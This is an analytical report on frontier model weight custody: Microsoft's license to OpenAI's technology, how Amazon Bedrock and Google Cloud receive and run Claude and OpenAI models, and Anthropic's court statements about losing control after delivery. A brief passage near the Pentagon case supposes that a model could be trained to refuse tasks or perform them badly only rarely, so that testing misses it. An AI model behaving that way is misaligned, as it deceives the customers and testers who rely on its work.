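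If OpenAI keeps a model internal, Microsoft therefore gets shorter access to it on the broader reading and none on the narrower one. The companies have not said how they would resolve a disagreement about whether OpenAI intends a model for internal use "only". Many models start out internal and become products months later, so the contract presumably has a rule for the period in between.

Even a clear right to an internal model would not mean that Microsoft has the files. The companies did not disclose any schedule for deliveries or any duty to tell Microsoft that a new internal model exists. These omissions matter more as OpenAI trains more of its models outside Azure.

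### The April 2026 amendment

Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated six months later, after OpenAI made a deal with Amazon in February 2026 that conflicted with Azure's exclusivity. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026).

According to OpenAI (2026), the amendment lets Microsoft keep its license to OpenAI's IP for models and products through 2032 but makes the license non-exclusive. Microsoft can do as much with the models as before, but it can no longer object if OpenAI licenses the same technology to someone else. OpenAI may also serve all its products on any cloud, including the API products that it previously had to keep on Azure.

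Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner. New OpenAI products go to Azure first, except where Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support" the features they need. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* replaced "and" with "or", and Foley paraphrased the condition as "unable or unwilling". With "or", OpenAI could launch elsewhere whenever Azure lacked a needed feature. With "and", Microsoft seems able to keep its priority by agreeing to build the feature. Under either wording, the weights of most new OpenAI products should be in Microsoft's data centers by launch day. The rule doesn't specify whether Microsoft's engineers or OpenAI's own staff run them there.

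Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from the models. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its own revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts the cap at $38 billion and projects that OpenAI will reach it around 2028.

On an earnings call two days after the amendment, Nadella said Microsoft had a royalty-free frontier model, with all the IP rights, until 2032 (transcript in Microsoft, 2026). Amy Hood, the finance chief, said free IP from partners helped Microsoft's profit margins. Because Microsoft pays no royalty, its main cost when it uses an OpenAI model is the computing power to run it, so it has a strong reason to run its own copies wherever OpenAI's models are good enough for the job.

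### Whether research IP and the expert panel survived

OpenAI and Microsoft did not mention research IP, the expert panel or AGI in the April announcement. Several commentators have nonetheless concluded that the AGI clause is gone. Foley infers this from the wording about payments. The Next Web reports that the amendment removes the clause entirely, but its account is unreliable because it wrongly reports that Microsoft, rather than OpenAI, had the power to determine whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

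The wording about payments doesn't support such a broad conclusion. After October 2025, four of Microsoft's terms depended on AGI. The April 2026 amendment made the revenue share independent of technical progress and removed the exclusivity that would have ended with AGI. The companies said nothing about the other two: the expiry of Microsoft's research rights and the compute thresholds on models it builds with OpenAI's IP.

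Those two terms probably remain in force. The companies called the April deal an amendment, and an amendment normally leaves the rest of a contract as it was. If so, the contract still provides for the panel, which could end Microsoft's research rights before 2030. But the companies also wrote that they wanted to simplify their partnership, and they may have dropped the panel without announcing it. Nadella's remark about having "all the IP rights" until 2032 is weak evidence either way, because he was answering an analyst's question and did not distinguish between models and methods.

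OpenAI's preparations for a stock market listing could settle these questions. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported in June that the company had confidentially submitted an S-1, the registration statement that US companies file before selling shares to the public. Outsiders can't read the confidential draft, but the public version of an S-1 has to describe the company's most important contracts, which would probably include Microsoft's license. Companies usually attach the contracts themselves, with sensitive passages blacked out.

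| | Before October 2025 | After October 2025 | After April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of released models | License, with copies running on Azure | License, including models built after AGI | License continues |
| Unreleased models | Extent of rights undisclosed; Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 before its release | Research IP: either access until verified AGI or 2030, or no right to the weights | Not mentioned; probably unchanged |
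| Methods | Access to "know-how" and staff placed inside OpenAI | Rights until verified AGI or through 2030 | Not mentioned; probably unchanged |
| Exclusivity | Exclusive license, though OpenAI could also sell its own models | Exclusive until verified AGI or through 2030 | None |
| Expiry for models and products | Before 2032, with no rights to AGI | Through 2032 | Through 2032 |

### What Microsoft does with OpenAI's technology

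Nadella told investors in April 2026 that Microsoft "fully plan[s] to exploit" the license. In the same transcript, Microsoft reported that it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to improve its products and lower the cost of running them. Nadella gave two examples from Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. One was a better way of searching a customer's documents in several steps. The other was a change to Researcher, a Copilot tool that writes reports, to adjust how much the model reasons according to the complexity of the request. Researcher became faster and more accurate.

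Neither change necessarily altered OpenAI's weights. Engineers could improve a multi-step search with ordinary software that decides which documents to fetch and when to call the model. The change to Researcher is more likely to have altered the weights, because developers often train a model further to teach it when to reason at length. But Microsoft could also have used a small program that estimates how hard a question is and picks a setting accordingly. Nadella's statement shows that Microsoft builds on OpenAI's technology for its own products, but not how deep the changes go.

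There is better evidence that Microsoft's engineers work directly with the models' inference code. In July, Microsoft (2026) reported that Maia 200, an accelerator it had designed, was running both OpenAI's models and Microsoft's own. OpenAI's models were not written for that chip. To move one onto it, engineers have to adapt the code for each type of calculation and usually rearrange the weights to suit the chip's memory. OpenAI's staff may have helped, but an organization that can do this has full operational access.

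As for chip designs, the October agreement let Microsoft keep rights to OpenAI's IP on data center hardware, and in April OpenAI said the companies were collaborating on "next-generation silicon". Microsoft's remarks about its Maia 200 chip are about the models that run on it, and don't establish whether any of OpenAI's hardware designs were used in it.

Microsoft also trains the MAI family of models, and by July 2026 it had released its first MAI reasoning model. Microsoft reported that it designed these models together with its chips and got 40% better performance per watt running them on Maia 200. The license would probably let Microsoft use OpenAI's methods in this work, and perhaps its weights, within the compute thresholds. But in April, Nadella described the MAI models as "first-party model work" and discussed innovation on OpenAI's IP separately, which suggests that the MAI models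 do not start from OpenAI's weights. This is weaker evidence about whether they use OpenAI's methods, which Microsoft's engineers had years to learn from OpenAI's staff.

### Copies and derived models after 2032

The companies did not explain in either announcement what Microsoft must do with its copies when the license ends. "Through 2032" could mean that Microsoft must then stop using every OpenAI model, or that it stops receiving new models but may keep using the ones it has. Nadella spoke of rights that Microsoft would have access to "all the way to '32", and Hood described the IP as free "for a long time". Both remarks fit the first reading somewhat better, although neither executive was addressing the question.

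Technology licenses often require the licensee to return or destroy its copies when the license ends, sometimes after a period for moving customers to something else. If Microsoft's license does, the requirement would cover the original files and presumably any versions Microsoft has fine-tuned, since those still consist mostly of numbers that OpenAI's training produced. A smaller model that Microsoft had trained to imitate an OpenAI model's answers would be a harder case, because it would contain none of the original weights, though much of its ability would come from them. Microsoft's right to keep such a model would depend on how the contract defines derived works, and the companies have not published that definition.

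The problem arises earlier for methods, because Microsoft's research rights end by 2030 if the October terms still apply. Even if Microsoft deletes documents and code, its engineers will remember which techniques worked. A contract can forbid them to use confidential methods, but OpenAI would have trouble proving that a later Microsoft model relied on one.

The newest copies will matter most in 2032. GPT-4 will have little commercial value by then, but a model that OpenAI releases that autumn could be among the best in the world when Microsoft's license to it runs out a few months later. Microsoft would have the weights, the inference code, engineers who know how to run the model, and customers who had just begun to depend on it.

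Microsoft is already reducing its dependence on OpenAI's models. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the company had begun using its own MAI models for some features where they were cheaper or made it easier to keep data in a particular country. Later that month, Microsoft told investors that one of its small coding models matched GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at a much lower cost, and that it was building its products so that any model could be swapped for another. Stan reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still handled most of Copilot's traffic. Microsoft therefore could not yet have given up its license in mid-2026 without harming its main AI product.

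## Claude and OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon runs copies of the leading models from both Anthropic and OpenAI for Amazon Bedrock, the managed model service of its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Neither developer has announced a license that gives Amazon as much freedom as Microsoft has with OpenAI's technology. Bedrock also offers models from other developers, including Meta, Mistral and Amazon itself, and customers pay for them all on their AWS bill. By April 2026, more than 100,000 customers were using Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock, according to Anthropic. OpenAI's frontier models became available there at the end of that month.

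### How Bedrock takes in another company's model

An AWS account is a closed-off part of the cloud with its own machines, storage and list of the people and programs that may use them. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS keeps a dedicated "model deployment account" for each outside model developer on Bedrock, which the developer can't access. The account that holds Claude therefore belongs to Amazon, and Anthropic's engineers can't log in to it.

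A developer can't install its own model on Bedrock, so it has to deliver the weights to AWS along with whatever else AWS needs to run them, including the tokenizer and the inference code. AWS then copies the delivery into the deployment account for that developer, loads the weights onto accelerators and connects the running model to Bedrock's API. Prompts and answers travel between the customer and this account over AWS's own network, so the developer sees neither.

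AWS has to repeat this in every Region where it offers the model. A Region is a group of data centers in one area, such as Ohio or Oregon. When AWS put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 on general sale, it offered GPT-5.5 only in Ohio and GPT-5.4 in both Ohio and Oregon. AWS promised in its launch announcement that all processing would stay in the Region the customer picked. It therefore could not send Oregon's requests to Ohio, and needed a full set of GPT-5.4's weights in each place. Every new Region adds at least one more copy, and usually many replicas.

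Amazon is in much the same position as Tidewater, the cloud service in the hypothetical case above, except that it also owns the servers, so it has physical custody of the weights as well as operational access. Its right to serve customers doesn't let it use the weights for its own purposes, such as improving Nova, its competing family of models. In practice, Amazon has a usable copy of each closed model on Bedrock. If Anthropic shut down tomorrow, AWS's engineers could keep Claude running but would get no new versions.

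A developer gains access to Bedrock's customers but gives up significant control, because it can't switch its model off there without AWS's help. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was unavailable on Bedrock for a time, and Amy Herzog, AWS's chief information security officer, announced its return in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. Since Anthropic had no access to the deployment accounts, AWS must have stopped and restarted the service. AWS could have stopped it by refusing requests, without deleting the weights.

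The developer also can't monitor for misuse as it would on its own service, so AWS does some of the monitoring. AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days for automated checks, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For OpenAI's closed models, it keeps only the traffic flagged by classifiers, which are programs that sort requests by risk. Some developers also make human review a condition of access to their models. In those cases, Amazon staff read the inputs and outputs and don't share them with the developer, according to AWS's *Data retention*. The developer therefore has to rely on Amazon to check for misuse, such as someone using its model to build a cyberweapon.

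### Who inside Amazon can reach the weights

AWS has tried to limit what its own employees can do. In 2025 it launched Mantle, a new inference engine for Bedrock, which is the software that loads models and processes customers' requests. No AWS employee can sign in to the machines that run Mantle, according to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*. AWS left out remote login tools such as Secure Shell, and its staff manage the machines through automated commands instead. The machines accept a software update only if it has a valid signature.

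The parts of Mantle that handle weights have a further safeguard, called attestation. When a machine starts, a security component produces a signed fingerprint of the software being loaded. Another system can compare this with the fingerprint of the approved version before sending the machine anything sensitive, such as a decryption key. If an engineer secretly installed a modified program to copy out the weights, the fingerprint would change and the machine would fail the check.

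These measures should make it hard for a rogue employee to copy Claude from a running server. They offer less assurance about the steps before the weights reach Mantle, when some people or programs at AWS have to receive the weights, store them and distribute them to the Regions. AWS's promise of "zero operator access" covers customers' prompts and answers, not the weights. Herzog wrote that Mantle had launched with "industry-leading" protection for model weights, but she gave no details.

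The design also does little to restrain Amazon as a company, because AWS writes the software and decides which updates to approve. AWS could approve an update that exported a set of weights if Amazon's management wanted it or a government ordered it. AWS already allows exceptions to its rule for customer data, where it describes zero operator access as subject to its abuse checks. The design therefore protects a developer on Bedrock well from a dishonest AWS engineer, if AWS's description is accurate, but the developer depends on its contract for protection from Amazon itself.

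### The Claude Platform on AWS

Anthropic now also sells Claude to AWS customers through the Claude Platform on AWS, which it announced in April 2026. AWS made the service generally available on May 11 (AWS, 2026). Customers sign in with their AWS accounts and pay through AWS, but Anthropic runs the service and operates the model.

AWS told customers that the new service processes their data "outside the AWS security boundary". The boundary marks where AWS's responsibility for the data ends, not where the servers are, and Claude usually still runs in AWS data centers. Anthropic uses AWS infrastructure to run the model and store customers' files, according to its *Claude Platform on AWS*. However, Anthropic may run the model outside AWS for workspaces (the project areas that customers set up) created before September 18, 2026. A company that signed up in the summer of 2026 may therefore have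 bought Claude through Amazon but had its requests processed on another host's servers.

| | Claude on Bedrock | Claude Platform on AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | AWS | Anthropic |
| Whose machines | AWS's | AWS's, but possibly another host's for workspaces created before September 18, 2026 |
| Who processes prompts and answers | AWS | Anthropic |
| Who sets usage limits | AWS | Anthropic |
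| When new models arrive | On Bedrock's release schedule | Usually the day Anthropic releases them |

The last row partly reflects how Bedrock adds models. Anthropic can offer a new Claude model on its own platform as soon as its engineers load the weights, but on Bedrock, AWS also has to deploy it.

On the Claude Platform, Amazon is closer to Stonegate, the landlord in the hypothetical case, because it has the hardware while Anthropic has the accounts that load and run the model. How closely Amazon resembles Stonegate depends on whether Anthropic alone controls the keys to its encrypted weights. Anthropic can monitor this service for misuse and shut it down without asking AWS.

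Anthropic keeps the platform's computing capacity separate from its own API's and Bedrock's. Anthropic also serves its own customers from AWS, so Amazon's data centers hold copies of Claude for all three services. Amazon operates only the Bedrock copies. A count of organizations with a usable copy would include Amazon once, but a thief who got into its data centers could try several systems, each run by different people.

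Anthropic directs customers to Bedrock if they need the higher US government security certifications, such as FedRAMP High for federal cloud services and Impact Levels 4 and 5 for military data. Some of the most sensitive uses of Claude therefore take place on a service that Anthropic can't access.

### Amazon as Anthropic's investor and supplier

Amazon began working closely with Anthropic in 2023 and had invested $8 billion in it by early 2026. On April 20, 2026, Amazon invested another $5 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more. The second amount depends on commercial milestones, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon, Anthropic Expand Strategic Collaboration* (2026).

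Amazon invested the $5 billion at a valuation of $350 billion, not counting the new money, so it bought about 1.4% of the company. It got a better price than other investors, who had paid on the basis of a $380 billion valuation in February and had since offered to invest at more than $800 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). As with Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, the shares do not include a right to the weights. Anthropic did not mention a license for Amazon's own use of Claude when it announced the deal.

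Anthropic, in turn, committed to spending over $100 billion on AWS technology in ten years, at least four times the most that Amazon would invest under the April deal. In return it secured up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors, with nearly one gigawatt due by the end of 2026. Anthropic calls AWS its primary provider for training and for its most critical cloud work, so it couldn't leave quickly if the two companies fell out. It also has reason to keep Amazon satisfied because Amazon could still invest the remaining $20 billion.

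Most of this capacity will use Trainium, Amazon's own accelerator. By April 2026 Anthropic was using more than a million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. Many of them are in Project Rainier, a cluster Amazon built for Anthropic's internal workloads, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon to invest up to $25B in Anthropic* (2026).

Amazon's hardware also stores copies of Claude made during training. Long training runs sometimes crash, so developers regularly save a checkpoint, a complete copy of the weights at that moment, and restart from the latest one. These checkpoints include versions of Claude that Anthropic has not finished or tested, and perhaps some that it will never release. Safety training usually comes near the end, so a late checkpoint may already have most of the final model's abilities but little or none of that training, leaving a thief few or no safeguards to remove.

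None of this gives Amazon operational access to the unfinished models. A checkpoint doesn't go through Bedrock's intake, because Anthropic runs its own training and has not yet delivered the model to the Bedrock team. Microsoft was in a similar position while OpenAI trained on Azure, except that Microsoft had a broad license to what was on its machines.

### OpenAI's agreements with Amazon

OpenAI became a major AWS customer in November 2025, when it signed a $38 billion contract for computing. The contract let OpenAI run its own work on Amazon's servers, but AWS still couldn't sell OpenAI's frontier models because Microsoft had exclusive rights to offer them through an API.

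On February 27, 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion at the start and $35 billion to follow once certain conditions were met, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI added $100 billion to its AWS contract over eight years and committed to using about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. AWS would be the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents, and the companies would jointly develop a "Stateful Runtime Environment" for Amazon to sell through Bedrock.

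The word "stateful" was important because Microsoft maintained that Azure remained the exclusive cloud provider of what a spokesperson called "stateless OpenAI APIs" (Carey, 2026, *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal*). OpenAI and Amazon could argue that a stateful product fell outside that exclusivity. With a stateless API, the customer's software has to send the model any earlier messages it needs with every request. A stateful service keeps the history, files and permissions itself, so an agent can pick up a task where it left off.

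The technical difference between a stateful service and a stateless API is small. A stateful service still has to assemble the relevant history and pass it to the model each time, much as a customer's software does with a stateless API. Microsoft could have argued that Amazon was selling the same API inside a larger product. The Financial Times reported in March that Microsoft was considering legal action, and according to TechSpot, an unnamed insider told the newspaper that Microsoft would sue if Amazon and OpenAI broke the contract. Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026) attributes the conflict to Frontier and the requirement that customers reach OpenAI's models through Azure.

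No court had to decide the point, because Microsoft gave up its exclusivity in the amendment of April 27. The next day, Amazon announced a limited preview of OpenAI's latest models on Bedrock. Adapting a frontier model to another company's inference engine probably takes more than a day, so AWS probably had the weights, or was at least preparing for them, before Azure's exclusivity ended. This may not have broken the October 2025 agreement, which mainly restricted where OpenAI could sell its models.

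GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, became generally available about a month later, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). AWS added three GPT-5.6 models in July. In September, within five months of the amendment, it added GPT-6 Astra, which Amazon (2026) described as OpenAI's most capable model to date. Bedrock had offered none of OpenAI's frontier models before the amendment.

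In August, Bedrock also got GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model that OpenAI trained for cybersecurity work. Only eligible customers can use it, and they enroll through OpenAI or AWS. AWS's security teams also use it to find and fix vulnerabilities. The weights of such a model would be particularly valuable to a hostile state, so the security of AWS's deployment accounts matters more for this model than for an ordinary chatbot.

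### Whether AWS runs OpenAI's models itself

The evidence is that AWS runs OpenAI's models on Bedrock in the same way as it runs Claude there, and that OpenAI did not keep control of them. OpenAI could have kept control, as Anthropic does with the Claude Platform on AWS.

Amazon says the GPT-5.6 models run on Bedrock's "next-generation inference engine", with zero operator access. The engine is AWS's own software. Customers send requests to the same Mantle address that AWS uses for Claude, and they don't have to agree to share data with OpenAI. AWS also decides how long to keep flagged traffic. This suggests that OpenAI's engineers don't operate the service.

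AWS's statement that developers can't enter the deployment accounts covers every developer on Bedrock, with no exception for OpenAI. AWS's *Run NVIDIA Nemotron and OpenAI GPT OSS models on Amazon Bedrock* adds that AWS designed the engine with isolated deployment accounts. The post describes the engine in connection with OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download, but it would be strange for AWS to isolate those and let outsiders into the accounts that hold a secret model.

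The agent service on Bedrock includes OpenAI's "harness", the program that gives a model its tools and manages its work on long tasks. Amazon says that all of the model's computation for these agents takes place on Bedrock. OpenAI could therefore influence how the agents behave through the harness, even without access to the machines that hold its weights.

Amazon thus has custody of OpenAI's released models and can run them, much as Microsoft can. The main difference is in their legal rights. Microsoft may build on OpenAI's technology through 2032, whereas Amazon is known to have permission to sell the models and adapt them for certain products.

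### Customized OpenAI models for Amazon

The February deal included permission to adapt models. OpenAI and Amazon agreed to develop customized models for Amazon's customer-facing applications, and OpenAI said Amazon's teams would be able to "tailor OpenAI models" for the products and agents that serve its customers.

Amazon could get a customized OpenAI model without receiving the weights. Its teams could write instructions, choose examples of good answers and leave the training to OpenAI, then call the finished model through an API. Alternatively, OpenAI could give Amazon the weights and the fine-tuning code and let Amazon's engineers change the model. The companies did not disclose which arrangement they intended or who would own the resulting weights.

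The more limited arrangement is more likely because, in February 2026, Microsoft still had an exclusive license to OpenAI's technology, and giving Amazon the weights and the right to modify them would have risked a second dispute. Since April, OpenAI has been free to grant Amazon a license like Microsoft's, but it has not announced one.

Permission to tailor a model for a shopping assistant does not imply a right to study its weights, train Nova on its answers or sell a modified version to other companies. OpenAI described the customized models as an addition to the Nova models that Amazon's developers already use, which suggests that it expected the two to stay separate. But if a customized model runs on Bedrock, Amazon will have the files and the means to run them, and only the contract will determine what else it may do with them and whether it must delete them when the deal ends.

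### What Anthropic told the courts about control after delivery

Anthropic had to explain in court how much control it keeps over a model on someone else's servers. It had refused to let the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, canceled its contracts and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department argued, among other things, that Anthropic might disable Claude or secretly alter it during a military operation.

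Anthropic challenged the designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court asked the parties whether and how Anthropic could affect its models "before or after the models, or updates to them, are delivered". Anthropic replied that it had no "kill switch" and no way to see, control or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

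The department used Claude through other companies' platforms in secure government systems. Anthropic could not run its usual misuse filters there or check whether anyone was breaking its usage policy, which was only a contract term. Anthropic could shape the model through training before deployment, and the government then tested each version before using it.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down its control, because a hidden way into military systems would have supported the government's case. But the government had a strong incentive to prove that such access existed, and it backed away from the claim. The judge in a parallel California case found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to its technology after deployment. Developers also have no access to Bedrock's deployment accounts, so there is good reason to believe that they generally lose control of models that a cloud partner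 runs.

While the Pentagon was excluding Anthropic from defense work, it ordered that Claude stay available to the military for up to six months. Anthropic had offered to help with an orderly transition and did not try to cut off the service. The company said it could not have switched off the installed copies. It could have withheld new versions and sued, but the old version would have kept working for as long as the department and its suppliers chose to run it.

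The appeals court nevertheless upheld the designation on September 25, 2026, by two votes to one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Secretary of War "did not transgress any limits on his authority" and that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the Secretary's responsibility.

The department had also warned that Anthropic might alter Claude before an operation began, and evidence about installed copies could not rule that out. A developer that can't change the version in use still trains the next one, and could in theory train it to refuse certain tasks or perform them badly. Testing might miss this if the model did so only rarely. The customer therefore depends on the developer's honesty until delivery, after which the developer depends on the host's. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court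 to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

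## Claude on Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry

Google runs copies of Anthropic's Claude models for its cloud customers, much as Amazon does on Bedrock. Microsoft began selling Claude through its managed model service, Microsoft Foundry, in November 2025. For about the first seven months, Anthropic ran all of those models on its own infrastructure, and it still operates every Claude model that Microsoft sells. A cloud company can therefore sell a frontier model without having a usable copy of it.

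### Google as investor, supplier, host and rival

Google had invested about $23 billion in Anthropic by the time Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). It bought about $10 billion more at the offering price, which left it with 13.4% of the company, worth about $147 billion. Google may still invest much more. In April 2026 it committed up to $40 billion, of which $30 billion depends on milestones, and a contract caps its stake at 15%, according to Fortune (2026).

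Google has no ordinary vote in return for this money. Both Google and Amazon, which owns 14.6%, hold Class N stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, this class has no voting rights "except as otherwise required by law" and its holders are mainly strategic business partners. If Google sells shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become Class A stock with one vote each. A company set up by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust elects a majority of the directors. Microsoft had far more formal power at OpenAI in 2019, when it could block a merger or a restructuring alone.

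Google has more influence as a supplier. It designs its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and in October 2025 it agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million of them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts their power at more than a gigawatt. On April 6, 2026, Anthropic signed another TPU agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that the companies gave no dollar figure, but SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic agreed to buy several gigawatts of capacity from the two.

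Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion under a commitment that runs from April 2026 to July 2033, even if it uses less computing than that amount would buy, according to the final prospectus, which Lichtenberg quotes. That averages more than $16 billion a year. Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon over ten years, or $11 billion a year. By this measure Google is the larger supplier, although Anthropic calls AWS its primary provider for training. The minimum payments to Google are also more than three times the roughly $33 billion that Google has invested in Anthropic.

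Google also competes with Anthropic, offering its Gemini models to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that its cloud partners may prioritize their own computing needs and those of competitors in which they have invested. It also warns that they may gain insight into its operations that helps their own AI products. A host could learn some of this without opening the weight files. The number of accelerators a model occupies, how fast it responds and the daily pattern of demand all give clues about its size and what it costs to run.

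### The copies that Google operates

Google sells Claude through Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. Customers can now choose between two versions, one run by Google and one by Anthropic. Google operates the older version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. Google also sets the usage limits, bills customers and governs how the service handles their data.

Neither company describes how Anthropic delivers the weights, but Google could hardly run the service without them. *Claude at scale on Google Cloud* (Larbi and Nardini, 2026) describes how Google's platform assigns computing power, adds machines as demand grows and moves work elsewhere after a failure. To add capacity, Google has to load the weights onto more accelerators. It also needs the tokenizer and inference code, and has to be able to start the whole system without waiting for Anthropic.

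In documentation for its product Cowork, Anthropic told customers that it would receive no conversation data if they used Claude through Bedrock or Vertex AI. *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure* (Sondre, 2026), a question on Microsoft's support forum, quotes the passage. This is further evidence that Anthropic's own servers do not produce the answers, because Anthropic could not keep that promise if they did.

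Google also decides when to retire each Claude model on its service, and its dates can differ from Anthropic's. For example, a June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* gave August 5 as the retirement date for Claude Opus 4.1 on Foundry, which follows Anthropic's schedule. Anthropic still listed the model on Google's service in November, three months after that date. Google may well have agreed the later date with Anthropic, but it evidently has a working copy that doesn't depend on Anthropic's own service.

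The service requires copies of Claude's weights on at least two continents. With the global version, Google sends each request to any region that has spare capacity. Larbi and Nardini give the example of traffic moving from us-central1 (Iowa) to europe-west1 (Belgium), which works quickly only if the weights are ready in both places. For a higher price, customers can keep their requests within the United States or the European Union or, only for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and older models, within a single region. Google therefore decides which data centers run the newest versions of Claude within the area a customer chooses.

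Google, which makes Gemini, has copies of the most capable models that Anthropic has released. The Google-managed service lists Claude Fable 5.2 and also Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic makes available only to a limited group of customers.

### What Google says about access by its staff

Google says much more about protecting customers' data than about protecting Claude. Google Cloud promises "in-boundary data processing" for the version it manages, which means prompts and answers stay within Google's cloud. Larbi and Nardini describe login rules, activity logs and a network perimeter that a customer can set up around its resources to keep data from leaking. A bank could use these tools to stop its employees from sending client files to an outside account, but the tools are not meant to stop a Google engineer from copying the model.

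Larbi and Nardini do not explain which Google employees can access Claude's weights, who controls the encryption keys, or how Google separates the people who run Claude from those who develop Gemini. Amazon's account of Bedrock also has gaps, but outsiders have even less information about Google's arrangements.

Google has the engineers and tools to protect Claude's weights well, because it has to guard Gemini's weights on its own infrastructure. It also has a reason to, since a theft of Claude from its data centers would badly damage its cloud business. Whether it gives Claude the same protection as Gemini depends on its contract with Anthropic, which neither company has published. Google probably has the legal right to use the weights only to serve customers, since neither company has announced a license for Google to use them in its own research.

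### The version that Anthropic runs on Google Cloud

On October 22, 2026, Anthropic made a second Claude service generally available on Google Cloud. Customers log in and pay through Google, but Anthropic runs the service and processes the data, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026). *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) presents this service as an addition to the Google-managed version, which continues.

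Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* makes clear that the models still run on Google's machines. Google therefore hosts one set of copies for Anthropic to run and runs another set itself, just as Amazon hosts the Claude Platform on AWS and runs Bedrock. The Anthropic-run service appeals to customers because they get new models and features on the day Anthropic launches them. It changes little for the security of the weights as long as Google also keeps running its own service, because Google would still have a usable copy even if nearly every customer moved to Anthropic's.

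In the same week, on October 21, Google opened a private preview of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on Google Cloud to selected business customers. Digital Matters reports that the models run on dedicated Google Cloud infrastructure but that neither company has said who operates them from day to day. Google thus has physical custody of some of OpenAI's best models, but it is unclear whether it can run them by itself. Google listed confidential computing for the service as "coming soon".

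### How Microsoft sold Claude without running it

Microsoft made its deal with Anthropic on November 18, 2025. According to AllMind, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Azure. Microsoft introduced Claude in Foundry the same day (Microsoft, 2025).

While Claude in Foundry was in preview, though, its models were not hosted on Azure. Anthropic told developers that the models "run on Anthropic's infrastructure" and described the arrangement as "a commercial integration for billing and access through Azure". This was still the case in mid-June 2026.

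Customers set up Claude in Foundry, received a key from Microsoft and sent requests to an Azure web address. Microsoft checked the key and recorded the usage for billing, while Anthropic ran the model. Microsoft therefore needed no weights, tokenizer or inference code, and it could not have kept selling Claude if Anthropic had withdrawn the service. By contrast, Microsoft had its own copies of OpenAI's models and could have gone on serving GPT-4 in November 2023, when OpenAI's staff were threatening to leave.

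The phrase "Anthropic's infrastructure" refers to machines that Anthropic ran but did not necessarily own, since it rents much of its computing from the hyperscalers. According to ConductAtlas's summary, Anthropic's list of outside companies that process its customers' data names Amazon, Google and Microsoft as infrastructure providers for all of its products. A customer's request to Microsoft may therefore have ended up on a server in an Amazon or Google data center, or even back on Azure, on machines that Anthropic was renting for its own use.

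This arrangement protected Anthropic's weights, but Microsoft lost some customers because of it. Microsoft hosts the ordinary outside models in its catalog and takes responsibility for processing their prompts and outputs, but it did neither for Claude. In April 2026, a user named Sondre asked on Microsoft's forum when Claude in Foundry would run on Azure's European infrastructure, as it already did on Amazon's and Google's.

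### The move onto Azure

Microsoft and Anthropic made Claude in Foundry generally available in June 2026, with a choice of where the model runs. In one option, Azure machines handle everything from receiving the request to the GPU computation, Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports, citing Microsoft's documentation. The other option, "hosted on Anthropic", is the earlier preview, renamed, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*.

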